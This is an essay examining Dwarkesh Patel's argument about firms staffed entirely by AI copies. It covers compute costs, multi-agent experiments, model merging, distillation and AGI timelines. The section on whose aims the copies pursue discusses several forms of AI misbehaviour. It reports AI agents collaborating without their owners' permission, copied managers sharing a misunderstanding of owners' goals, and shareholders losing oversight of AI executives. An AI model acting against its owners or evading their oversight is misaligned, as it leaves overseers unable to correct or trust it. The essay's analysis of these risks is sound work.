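# Dwarkesh Patel's argument about fully automated firms

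## The essay and what it assumes

A fully automated firm is a company in which every worker and manager is an AI system. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, company heads and historians, described how such a company might work in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he published on his Dwarkesh Podcast site on 31 January 2025. He developed it with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked on AI forecasts at the research group Epoch AI. By that April, Erdil and Besiroglu were launching Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Patel is an investor in the company.

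Patel offered the essay as loose speculation. In a note at the top, he said he was "25% sure" that it roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean the descendants of today's language models once they can do basically anything a human can do. The 25% applies only if AGI exists, and he gave no number for whether or when it will arrive.

Patel was more cautious in December 2024, when the essay was still in draft. He told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in *Human evolution and AI evolution* (2024) that even after AGI arrived, it would probably take many years to work out how to make an AI firm efficient, since people needed thousands of years to learn how to run large organisations. He left that remark out of the published essay. An animated version of about ten minutes, *What will automated firms look like?* (2025), followed on 1 May 2025.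 Its makers generated all the footage with Google's video model Veo 2. Google sponsored the video and is also the essay's running example of a company.

### The thesis

Patel thinks that even people who expect human-level AI soon are picturing the wrong thing. They ask how smart one model will be, and imagine a world where everyone has a brilliant assistant who never sleeps. He argues that they overlook the collective advantages of digital workers, which don't depend on "raw IQ". A firm can copy, merge, distill and scale up these workers, and let them evolve.

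Greenberg had made the same point by supposing that AI tops out at the level of a very capable person. A million copies could still share information far better than a million employees can, and could run much faster than a brain. Patel did not dispute this. The thesis therefore doesn't require superintelligence, but because the company would have no people in it, AI must be able to do every job, including the dull and awkward ones.

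Some economics and some machine learning come into the argument, and a few terms do most of the work.

A firm directs its employees to do work that could instead be bought through separate purchases on a market. The economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets are so good at allocating work. His answer was that using a market has transaction costs, because finding someone to do a job, bargaining over terms and supervising the result all take time and money. Patel illustrates this with a company that has to rehire its staff and rent a new office every morning. Coordination inside a firm also takes time and money, and on Coase's theory firms grow as these internal costs fall.

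One of those internal costs is the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acting for another has different aims or better information. In the April 2025 interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil described it as a worker's incentives differing from those of the manager, the firm or the shareholders. For example, a salesman on commission may sign up customers who will never pay.

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, so copying the weights copies the model and its skills. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, and a firm pays for it instead of paying an AI worker a wage.

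### The argument in steps

Patel organizes the essay under headings such as "Copy", "Merge" and "Evolve" and does not number his premises. They are roughly as follows.

1. AGI exists. AI systems can do the work of engineers, managers and chief executives as well as people can.
2. A firm can copy any such worker, complete with judgement and unwritten knowledge of the company, and can copy whole teams the same way. One more copy costs only the compute to run it.
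3. Copies of one AI executive can fill every management post, so that the whole firm works from a single plan and towards the same ends.
4. Copies can pool what they learn. A central model, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, sends out copies and later merges their experience back into itself.
5. Firms can distill the large model, which means training smaller, specialised models to reproduce what it does in one line of work.
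6. Compute replaces talent as the scarce input, and firms spend it most heavily on the decisions that are worth most, chiefly those at the top.
7. A firm that consists of software can reproduce itself with its successful practices intact, so competition can select among firms much as nature selects among organisms.

From these Patel concludes that AI firms will "grow, coordinate, improve, and be selected-for at unprecedented speed".

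The argument depends on some premises more than others. It needs AGI, because otherwise there is nothing to copy, and very little of the rest matters unless copying is cheap. If merging turned out to be slow or lossy, a firm could still put a thousand excellent engineers on a project overnight, so the claim about growth would survive, but the claims about coordination and improvement would lose much of their support. The premise that whole firms can be reproduced could also fail on its own, since a company might copy its staff well and still fail to copy whatever made it succeed.

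Even the three people who developed the argument give it different weight. In the April 2025 interview, Erdil put the macroeconomic effect first, a huge increase in every input to production, and treated the internal organisation of firms as a smaller, later question. Patel called automated firms probably the most underrated tangible thing to understand about a future society with AI. Erdil began his explanation of why they would run better with incentives, because developers can shape an AI's preferences while employers can only select among people. Patel replied that incentives matter less than bandwidth, because one human leader cannot see what a large organisation is doing. Erdil agreed that bandwidth was the bigger factor, though he suspected that firms need a strong shared vision partly because their incentives are poor.

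### Forerunners and an early admirer

Earlier work anticipates much of Patel's argument. The premise about reproduction comes from Gwern Branwen, who asks in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over whole industries. Patel quotes him at length.

The other is a book by the economist Robin Hanson, *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is a brain emulation, made by scanning a human brain and running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. Hanson assumes this becomes cheap, perhaps within a century, and applies standard economics to the result. A firm trains one em for a job and copies it a million times, so training costs little per worker. Firms also copy whole teams together. Almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware, and the economy may double every few weeks. Hanson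 also expects firms to be larger and better managed, with higher market shares.

Patel states that his essay is not about emulations of existing people. Hanson, who does write about such emulations, or "ems", assumes that nobody will understand brains well enough to reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. Most em work is done by short-lived copies that finish a task and then end or retire, so the firm loses whatever they might have learned from it. Firms in Hanson's world can therefore copy workers but mostly can't merge them in Patel's sense. They also still have office politics, because Hanson expects groups of copies of the same person to form shifting coalitions inside firms and cities and to put a lot of resources into lobbying. If Hanson is right about copied minds in general, the copies that staff a firm won't automatically share one purpose.

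The economist Tyler Cowen linked to Patel's essay in a blog post, *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*, calling it "important throughout" and wondering whether Patel had "imbibed a dose of Garett Jones". Cowen did not explain the remark. Jones, also an economist, tries to explain in his book *Hive Mind* why a person's own IQ predicts their earnings only modestly, yet the countries with the highest average scores are about eight times as prosperous as those with the lowest. He argues that cognitive skill also benefits everyone nearby, through saving, cooperation, better-informed voting and teamwork in which one person's mistake can ruin the product.

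Like Patel, Jones shifts attention from the individual to the group, but he still holds that the members' average ability drives the result. He also reports that Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko, whose cross-country findings he builds on, thought the simple estimates overstated the causal effect. Patel's collective advantages come from the workers being software and would exist at any given level of ability. Jones's and Patel's arguments fit together best on teamwork, because a firm that could put a copy of its best worker in every position would have no weak member to spoil the work.

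### When would AGI arrive?

Everything in the essay waits on the premise that AGI exists, and the forecasts for that have moved a good deal since January 2025.

In the April 2025 interview, Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu adjusted that by five years or about 20%. (Patel's title gives thirty years, although 2045 was twenty years away.) Besiroglu reasoned that over the previous decade AI had gained a broad new competence, such as game-playing, language or abstract reasoning, about once every three years, or once for every thousandfold increase in training compute. Several more seemed necessary, including coherence over long stretches of work and the ability to act independently. But he saw room for only three or four further tenfold increases in compute before the cost reached a sizeable share of world output,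 which would be enough for roughly one more competence from scaling alone. Erdil added that people mistake tasks for jobs. Booking flights, for example, is only a small part of a travel agent's day.

Patel expected progress somewhat sooner than his collaborators did. In June 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he gave even odds that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role by 2032. He thought the missing ability was continual learning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he still described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term".

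Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November he had changed his mind, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he wrote that AIs would match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. His reason was that models had quickly solved many well-defined problems in mathematics, and he thinks much of AI research is similar, because researchers can directly measure whether a new training method works. He also cited METR, an independent evaluator, which found that Anthropic's rate of progress on well-scoped tasks was twice what it had been a year earlier.

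Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he nonetheless agreed that existing models are worse than humans at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor, the role he had used in 2025 to illustrate learning on the job. His date of 2030 therefore depends on his prediction that AI will speed up AI research so much that one year brings as much progress as the whole span from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

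Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop will run so far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), his median estimate for full automation was 2040. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. They disagree about whether better AIs could keep improving AI through many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil thought this was 10–20% likely within three years, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

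Kokotajlo's own dates have moved back and forth too. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. By early 2026, his median for when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028, as he and his colleagues report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In November the group forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI researchers able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

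These dates refer to different events. Erdil's 2045 was for remote work, his 2040 is for full automation, and the group's 2027 is for AI research alone. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster, warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. The demanding definitions are the ones relevant to Patel's argument, and they give later dates. Even in the "extreme" scenario modelled by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), AI does a little under half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Automation may also reach different parts of a company at different times. In *Looking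 back from 2041*, an imagined history, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. AI takes over management during the following years, and much of the physical work isn't automated until cheap robots arrive in the late 2030s.

None of this counts against the argument itself, which has the form "if AGI exists, then firms will look like this". A later date delays the conclusion without refuting it. The arithmetic is simple if one takes Patel's 25% at face value:

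P(such firms by year *t*) ≤ P(AGI by year *t*) × 0.25

The formula gives an upper bound because firms would need time to reorganise after AGI arrived. Someone who gives AGI even odds by 2030 gets a ceiling of 12.5% for that year, and someone who gives it even odds by 2040 gets the same ceiling ten years later. The forecasters disagree about the first factor, the probability of AGI by a given date. The second factor depends on whether copying, merging and selection would work as Patel describes, so changing the date doesn't affect it.

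## Copying workers: cost, compute and loyalty

In his essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel describes an automated firm turning capital into compute and compute into equivalents of its best people. To add excellent engineers, the firm would rent chips, whereas a company hiring people has to find them, outbid their current employers and wait while they learn how the company works. Patel asks what Google could do with a million AI engineers as good as Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its most admired engineers.

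Patel would copy teams too. One of his examples is the "Traitorous Eight", the engineers who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to found a rival, and he imagines a firm putting a group like that on a thousand projects at once. In August 2024, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen had told him that developers can train each model separately but can't really train the interaction between models, so a firm that finds a group that works well would copy the whole group.

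Patel expects copying to change management even more than ordinary labour. Sundar Pichai can't personally oversee 200,000 employees and hundreds of products, but an AI version of him could, given enough chips. Patel imagines copies of it replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers. The copies would set every product's strategy, review every code change, handle all negotiations and answer every customer's message.

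### What a copy costs

Training is a one-off expense, and after that each copy adds only its own running cost. If training costs *T*, *n* copies share the model, and running one copy for a year costs *k*, then for a model that stays in use for one year:

cost per copy = *T*/*n* + *k*

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that training costs $10 billion and that each copy occupies one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, around the clock. In a 2026 blog post, *why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Patel says he thinks an H100 could rent for $250,000 a year once it can run a human-level software engineer, about 15 times the current rent of roughly $17,000. The last column uses the $250,000 figure.

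| Copies | Training cost per copy | Total per copy, chip at $17,000 a year | Total per copy, chip at $250,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $10,017,000 | $10,250,000 |
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $117,000 | $350,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $27,000 | $260,000 |

With a thousand copies, training accounts for nearly all of the cost. With a million, it costs less than renting the compute to run them, which is why Patel thinks a firm could afford to give its AI workers the equivalent of a PhD in every relevant field. General training is cheaper per copy than company-specific training because a developer can divide the cost among all its customers. The cost of teaching a model one company's codebase is spread over only that company's copies.

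Patel writes that once a firm has one engineer of Jeff Dean's calibre, "the marginal copy costs pennies". Duplicating the file of weights costs almost nothing, but a copy has to run on a chip to do any work. Renting a chip costs $17,000 a year, or about three cents a minute, so pennies would pay for a minute or two of work. A full-time copy would still be very cheap for one of the best engineers in the world. A million of them would cost $17 billion a year.

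The $250,000 price may not last. Patel bases it on what software engineers earn now, and he doesn't expect the supply of compute to catch up quickly. He estimates that the compute available to AI labs triples each year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.4, new factories 1.2, and AI taking manufacturing capacity from other devices 1.8. The capacity that AI can take from other devices starts to run out by the end of 2027. Prices are already rising. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips, about twice the spot price.

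If this is right, a copied engineer would eventually cost about as much as a human one. The firm would still gain from hiring instantly and from getting an engineer as good as Jeff Dean for the price of an average one, but it would save little on wages.

I would not put much weight on the exact figure of $250,000.

Patel doubts that ten million extra engineers would make one more engineer worth less, as a larger supply ordinarily would. He points out that economists generally find skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, though he concedes that this shock might be too large and too fast for that to hold. The comparison is also imperfect because immigrants spend their wages, which creates demand for other people's work. The $250,000 figure is what the work is worth to a buyer. Competing sellers of compute might have to accept much less, and one commenter under the post guessed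 $50,000. If the last copy were worth less, copies would stay cheap, though all ten million together could still be worth an enormous amount.

The cost of running a copy depends on how much computing it needs as well as on the price of chips. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the price of any fixed level of capability falls rapidly. A firm content with last year's AI engineer might therefore pay less each year even while chip rents rise, but a firm that needs the best model has to bid against the AI labs. In an August 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel (no relation), the founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, put the base cost of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. He expects compute to become cheap again eventually, once robots can turn sand and copper into computers.

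### One agent or many

As a reader commented beneath the original essay, finite compute also affects how many copies a firm should put on one job. A firm with a fixed budget can spend it all on one agent or split it among *n* agents, each of which gets 1/*n* of the tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). The group finishes at most *n* times sooner for the same money, and reaches that speed only if its members never need to communicate. The reader guessed that AI workers would be fast enough for cost to matter more than time, so firms would lean towards a single agent. The reader also estimated that all the AI clusters in the United States could run a workforce only in the tens of millions.

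Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to agree. Call the correct answer *Y*, everything a single agent has in front of it *C*, and the messages it would pass to a colleague *M*. Because *M* comes from *C*, it can't contain more information about the answer:

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Each handover can lose information but cannot add any. Tran and Kiela then gave single agents and five kinds of team equal budgets of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. The single agent scored highest, or statistically tied for highest, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. The margins were often small. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39% and teams of debaters 38%.

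The inequality assumes that one agent can hold all the relevant information and use it well. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can't do this, for example because the text is too long or too noisy. All of Google's information won't fit in one model's context, so their result is a better guide to choosing between one agent and a team for a single task than to organising a company.

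Teams of AI agents do much better on some tasks than on others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in four kinds of team, on six sets of tasks. All 260 configurations had the same tools, prompts and average number of reasoning tokens. Overall, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better, because its members could research separate parts of the question at the same time. But on a Minecraft crafting task, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

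Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is uncertain, because the effect behind it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks. If the threshold does hold, teams of AGIs would probably not help on tasks like these, since a single AGI would solve far more than 45% of them.

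Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the threshold on customer service, one of the jobs Patel gives to his AI Sundars. They simulated about 7,950 conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers and held each team to a single token allowance, a stricter control than matching averages. Teams scored 28 percentage points lower on average. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in the two cases where the threshold predicts a benefit, the team at best drew level, using 5.5 times as many tokens. Some of that gap surely comes from a design fault. The planning agent was never given the tool descriptions, and the agent working with it carried out only about a quarter of its database changes exactly as instructed.

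The best evidence for copying comes from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 100 copies of one fairly small model 12 hours on each of 12 technical tasks, such as speeding up chip code or writing formal proofs, and kept only the best result. Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On one proof-writing task, the teams scored 54.8 and the lone agents 19.0. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried a single team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%.

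On three tasks, teams in which one agent assigned the work did worse than teams without a manager and even lone agents, because the workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. Kim and colleagues did find that a coordinator limited the spread of mistakes. Still, these results fit Patel's idea of replicating a good small team much better than his idea of running everything through copies of one chief executive. He could reply that his firm would have as many managers as it needed, so nobody would have to wait.

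### The most expensive job

Patel's clearest example of a job worth a huge amount of compute is the chief executive's. He says it would be worth it for Google to spend $100 billion a year on inference for mega-Sundar, which is about what its parent company, Alphabet, earned in net profit in 2024. He argues that one strategic insight could be worth billions and one overlooked risk could cost tens of billions. With that much compute, mega-Sundar could simulate what regulators would do if Google bought eBay, and then evaluate a thousand other strategies.

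The same $100 billion would rent nearly six million engineers at $17,000 a chip, or 400,000 at $250,000. Adding to mega-Sundar's budget makes sense only while another dollar spent there earns more than another dollar spent on engineers.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model that shows roughly how fast the returns shrink. If the values of the options follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected value of the best of *N* options is *μ* + *σa*, where *a* grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*). The best of 100 strategies is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so using ten times the compute raises the expected value of the best strategy by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. That gain could easily be worth the money for a company of Google's size.

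A firm would struggle to tell which of the thousand strategies is best. Wang and colleagues had a program that scored every attempt, but no such program exists for a five-year plan. A firm that simulates a thousand plans and picks the one with the highest score will tend to pick one whose score is too high. There is also a little evidence against spending so heavily at the top. On a web-research test, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, in all three model families. Patel's more modest claim, that the right budget for mega-Sundar is more than one billion dollars, is easier to defend.

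### Whose aims the copies pursue

Patel claims that a firm of copies has no principal-agent problem, because no employee works for anything other than Google's bottom line. He conflates disagreement among the copies with disagreement between the copies and the owners, which could occur even if the copies all agreed with one another.

Copying helps reduce disagreement among the copies, because they start with the same weights and so the same dispositions. Hadfield and Koh (2025) accept part of the argument in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They write that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an AI agent's rewards so that it doesn't shirk, which would make much supervision unnecessary. Copies could still conflict, as Hanson expects emulated workers to, because a copy in sales and a copy in the legal department would have different information and targets.

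Having identical weights does not align the copies with the owners. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying a reward to writing a contract. Neither covers every situation, so a system can be very good at optimising without anyone being sure what it is optimising. They mention a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code, which also suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

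Copying spreads any such flaw through the whole firm. Suppose a manager has a 1% chance of misunderstanding what the owners want. Among 30,000 human managers whose mistakes are independent, about 300 will misunderstand, and the others may notice. With 30,000 copies of one manager, there is a 99% chance that none of them misunderstands and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of mistaken managers is the same, but if all the copies are wrong, nobody inside the firm is in a position to object. Hadfield and Koh also worry that the mistakes of copied agents would not cancel out across the economy as a whole.

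Agents can also work together without their owner's permission. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that METR and the safety group Redwood Research found about 1,200 OpenAI agents doing this.

Patel makes one exception in a note to the essay. He expects the principal-agent problem between the AI managers and the shareholders to get worse, because the managers will "suddenly know everything" while the shareholders still know "roughly nothing". This exception is very large, because owners of ordinary companies often learn about trouble when managers quarrel, resign or talk to the press, and a firm whose managers all agree would give no such warnings. Shareholders could employ AI auditors, and Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may be better than people at monitoring other agents that act at superhuman speed.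 But an auditor running on the same weights as the managers would probably have the same blind spots, so the owners would want one from a different developer.

### A human at the top

Branwen instead expected humans to keep leading firms. He told Patel that automation would start with the lowest jobs and work upwards, because that is more palatable, until human executives were overseeing a firm of AIs. Like Steve Jobs, the chief executive would look at each proposal from the AI staff and reject the bad ones. Branwen thought that if people keep any advantage over AI, it should be in long-term vision. Firms run entirely by AI would keep making short-sighted choices that were easy to justify but didn't quite work out, and firms with a human leader would beat them.

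Branwen's forecast depends on people keeping that advantage, which Patel's definition of AGI more or less rules out. Even if people did keep it, one person reading proposals from a million workers would be a worse bottleneck than the managers in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Branwen's guess about which ability would come last is still plausible, because a company only finds out whether a long-term strategy worked after years, which leaves very little feedback to train on.

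Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong for determining who should decide last in a chain of decisions. Each person or AI in the chain has some chance of correcting an error and some chance of introducing a new one, and those with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should decide last. Hadfield and Koh expect a human to decide last for now, but they don't think this is inevitable. Further progress in AI could reverse the order or leave people out of the chain altogether.

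## Merging and distilling: how knowledge would move inside the firm

The head of a firm can act only on the information that reaches them. In his essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel asks how much Sundar Pichai really knows about Google. Pichai reads dashboards and summaries that other people have filtered, so his picture of the company is bound to be incomplete. Knowledge also moves slowly between employees, who can't copy it from one brain to another and so spend years, sometimes decades, learning what their colleagues already know.

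Patel's remedy is for mega-Sundar to repeatedly send out distilled copies and merge what they learn back into itself. Tesla does something similar when it trains its self-driving model on records from millions of drivers. Patel thinks an AI firm could learn far more efficiently, through written summaries, shared latent representations (a model's internal numerical states) or precise changes to the weights. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

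### What the copies would share

Patel expects the copies to differ in skills and tacit knowledge, because he thinks these take up a lot of a model's parameters. Facts take little space to store. Llama-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, holds more facts about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert knows. If human-level intelligence needs more than a trillion parameters, 7 billion is less than 0.7% of them, so removing the physics from a plumbing model would save little space. Patel compares this to the body's cells, which each carry the whole genome and use only a little of it.

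The firm would have to distill often for the cycle to work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Patel interviewed the two engineers he would like to copy by the million. Dean imagined distilling a large, constantly changing model into an efficient one every day or even every hour. Shazeer replied that "we need better distillation" and, when Patel asked what was missing, said he just wanted it to work faster.

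### Written summaries

Text is the simplest way for copies to report back, and any model or human auditor can read it. It conveys facts, decisions and procedures well, but Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that it loses most of what people learn by doing. He imagines a saxophone class in which each student makes one attempt and the teacher then writes notes for the next. No student would play Charlie Parker on a first try, however good the notes became.

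He had run into a milder form of this with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which compresses long sessions into summaries. The agent would often undo an improvement he had worked hard to find with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

Summaries could also bring back the filtering that Patel wants to get rid of. If a million copies each wrote a 500-token report every day, Mega-Sundar would have 500 million tokens a day to read. The longest context windows held one to two million tokens, according to Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*. Mega-Sundar could divide the reading among several hundred instances of itself, but they would then have to summarise the summaries.

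### Latent representations

As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each token in a cache so that it can refer back to them. One model can pass this cache to another instead of writing a message. Patel thinks it would be hard for exact copies of a model to find a better way to communicate than sending each other their internal representations without loss.

Exact copies do have an advantage here. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, while different models generally need an adapter. The researchers train a separate adapter for each pair. Patel's specialised copies would have different weights, so they might need adapters too.

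Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the cache a copy needs. One copy of a small model read a maths problem and passed its cache to another. When the second copy could also see the problem, it scored 88.3% with only 10 of the cache's 288 parts, compared with 91.7% with all of them. When it couldn't see the problem, it did badly even with 150 parts. A copy that missed the original experience therefore needs most of the cache, which takes up much more memory than text.

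In the test that most resembled a firm, Chen and colleagues had two agents read separate documents before anyone had asked a question. A third agent then had to answer a question using what the first two passed on. In one configuration, the third agent answered 56% of questions exactly right when it received the other agents' caches, compared with 24% when it received the documents as text. Some of this gain may come from training, because the researchers trained the adapter for this task, while the agents using text had no adapter to train.

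In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier methods of latent communication by replacing each message with one about an unrelated question. The methods had improved accuracy by as much as 15.4 percentage points, yet swapping the messages changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The receiving models were benefiting from the trained connection and hardly using the content of the messages.

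Wu and colleagues then built a method in which the message does matter. The sender drafts an answer and passes on the internal states it forms while writing. On a test of general knowledge, a tiny receiver scored 37% alone, 78% with messages from a model 16 times its size, and 36% with messages about the wrong questions. It scored 72% when it received the same drafts as text.

This is strong evidence that latent messages can carry more than words, but they are still far from perfect communication. The larger model scored 75% by itself, so much of the improvement came from passing along answers to multiple-choice questions. Wu and colleagues also gave each model part of the evidence needed to answer a question. Latent messages beat text in all 14 of these comparisons, but in seven of them one of the models did better working alone.

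Patel suggests in a footnote that firms may want to keep communicating in discrete tokens rather than latent states, though the tokens need not be human words, because having to compress a thought forces the sender to find the insight. Good leaders make people keep things simple for the same reason. A result from Wu and colleagues fits this idea. When they sent the states that the larger model formed while only reading the question, it made almost no difference whether the message was about the right question. The messages became useful only when the sender had first written out an answer.

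### Changing the weights

Summaries and caches give mega-Sundar more to read, whereas changing its weights could give it new skills. The simplest way to do this is to add up what the copies have learned. If *W*₀ is the model they all started from and *W*ᵢ is copy *i* after its work, then:

*W*(merged) = *W*₀ + *λ* × Σ(*W*ᵢ − *W*₀)

Each difference *W*ᵢ − *W*₀ is what one copy learned, and *λ* sets how strongly to apply the total. This requires no further training.

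Merging doesn't work very well when the copies have learned overlapping or conflicting things. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four models, merged them in groups of two to twelve, and compared six merging methods on 16 benchmarks. Only the simple addition described above reliably improved on the original model, generally by less than 1%.

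Distillation works much better. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answers, and at each token it adjusts its predictions towards those of a specialist teacher. If *p* is the student's probability for each possible next token and *q* the teacher's, training reduces

*D* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

which is zero when the two agree. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding and then combined them into one model this way, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. AI companies therefore already use a version of Patel's cycle, but they do it before release and not while the model is at work.

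The best result comes from the video company Kuaishou. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists from one starting model, in skills including reasoning, visual perception and business tasks, then tried to combine all their skills in a single model of the same size.

| Model | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
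| Fine-tuned on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Best method of merging weights | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| The six specialists, each on its own skill | 73.67 | 100% |

Their method uses both merging and distillation. It first averages the weights of the starting model and all six specialists. The merged model is mediocre, but distillation works better when it starts from that model.

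Liang and colleagues recovered 97% of the gain, but they had help that a firm would often lack. Where a task had a checkable answer, they trained on questions that a specialist got right and the starting model got wrong. A firm couldn't select training examples this way from a copy's negotiation with a supplier, because a negotiation has no answer key. They also used only six specialists, all with the same architecture, while Patel wants to merge the experience of millions of copies.

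A student model can also score well on the tasks it trained on while getting worse at others. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on the kinds of mathematics problem they had trained on. On harder problems, the students scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from.

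Wang and colleagues also tested whether a student could combine skills it had learned from different teachers, such as writing code and handling long documents. On tasks that needed both skills, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. This is a serious problem for mega-Sundar, since the point of merging a sales copy with an engineering copy is to get a model that can use both kinds of knowledge together. It may be fixable, because students stopped losing ground on harder problems when they were trained with better teachers and broader data.

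Patel's claim that the firm would preserve all tacit knowledge perfectly is therefore too strong. But the transfer doesn't have to be perfect to beat how people learn. A firm that could pass on even half of an expert's skill in a day would have a large advantage over one that needs ten years to train a replacement.

### Population size and innovation

Patel takes his theory of why merging matters from Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution. In *The WEIRDest People in the World*, Henrich describes societies as collective brains, whose inventiveness depends on how freely information moves among people and between generations. Patel adds that population size has historically been the key factor in how fast a society produces ideas. An AI firm would have millions of workers and could share each lucky mistake or successful experiment with all of them at once.

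A million copies of a model will tend to try the same things because they begin with the same weights, whereas a million people differ in upbringing, training and temperament.

By December 2025, Patel himself expected diminishing returns from adding copies. He wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important the others had missed. He thought learning might follow a power law in the number of copies. If lessons grew with the square root of that number, for example, a thousandfold increase in copies would produce only about 32 times as many lessons.

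Copies that learn from different jobs would become more varied, but merging them would make them alike again. A firm that merges constantly would spread good ideas quickly but may end up with fewer of them. Henrich's theory gives a reason to want both variety and fast communication, but Patel's essay doesn't discuss the trade-off between them.

### Learning on the job

The cycle depends on continual learning, which Patel said in June 2025 was the main thing AI workers lacked. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, while a model began every session with the same abilities. He thought that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

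He also thought that if continual learning were solved, models could pool what all their copies learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Even without better algorithms, he thought, it might quickly become a superintelligence in practice.

The main technical difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what a model already knows. Developers can reduce it by mixing in old data, or by freezing the model and training a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. Transformer compares such an adapter to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

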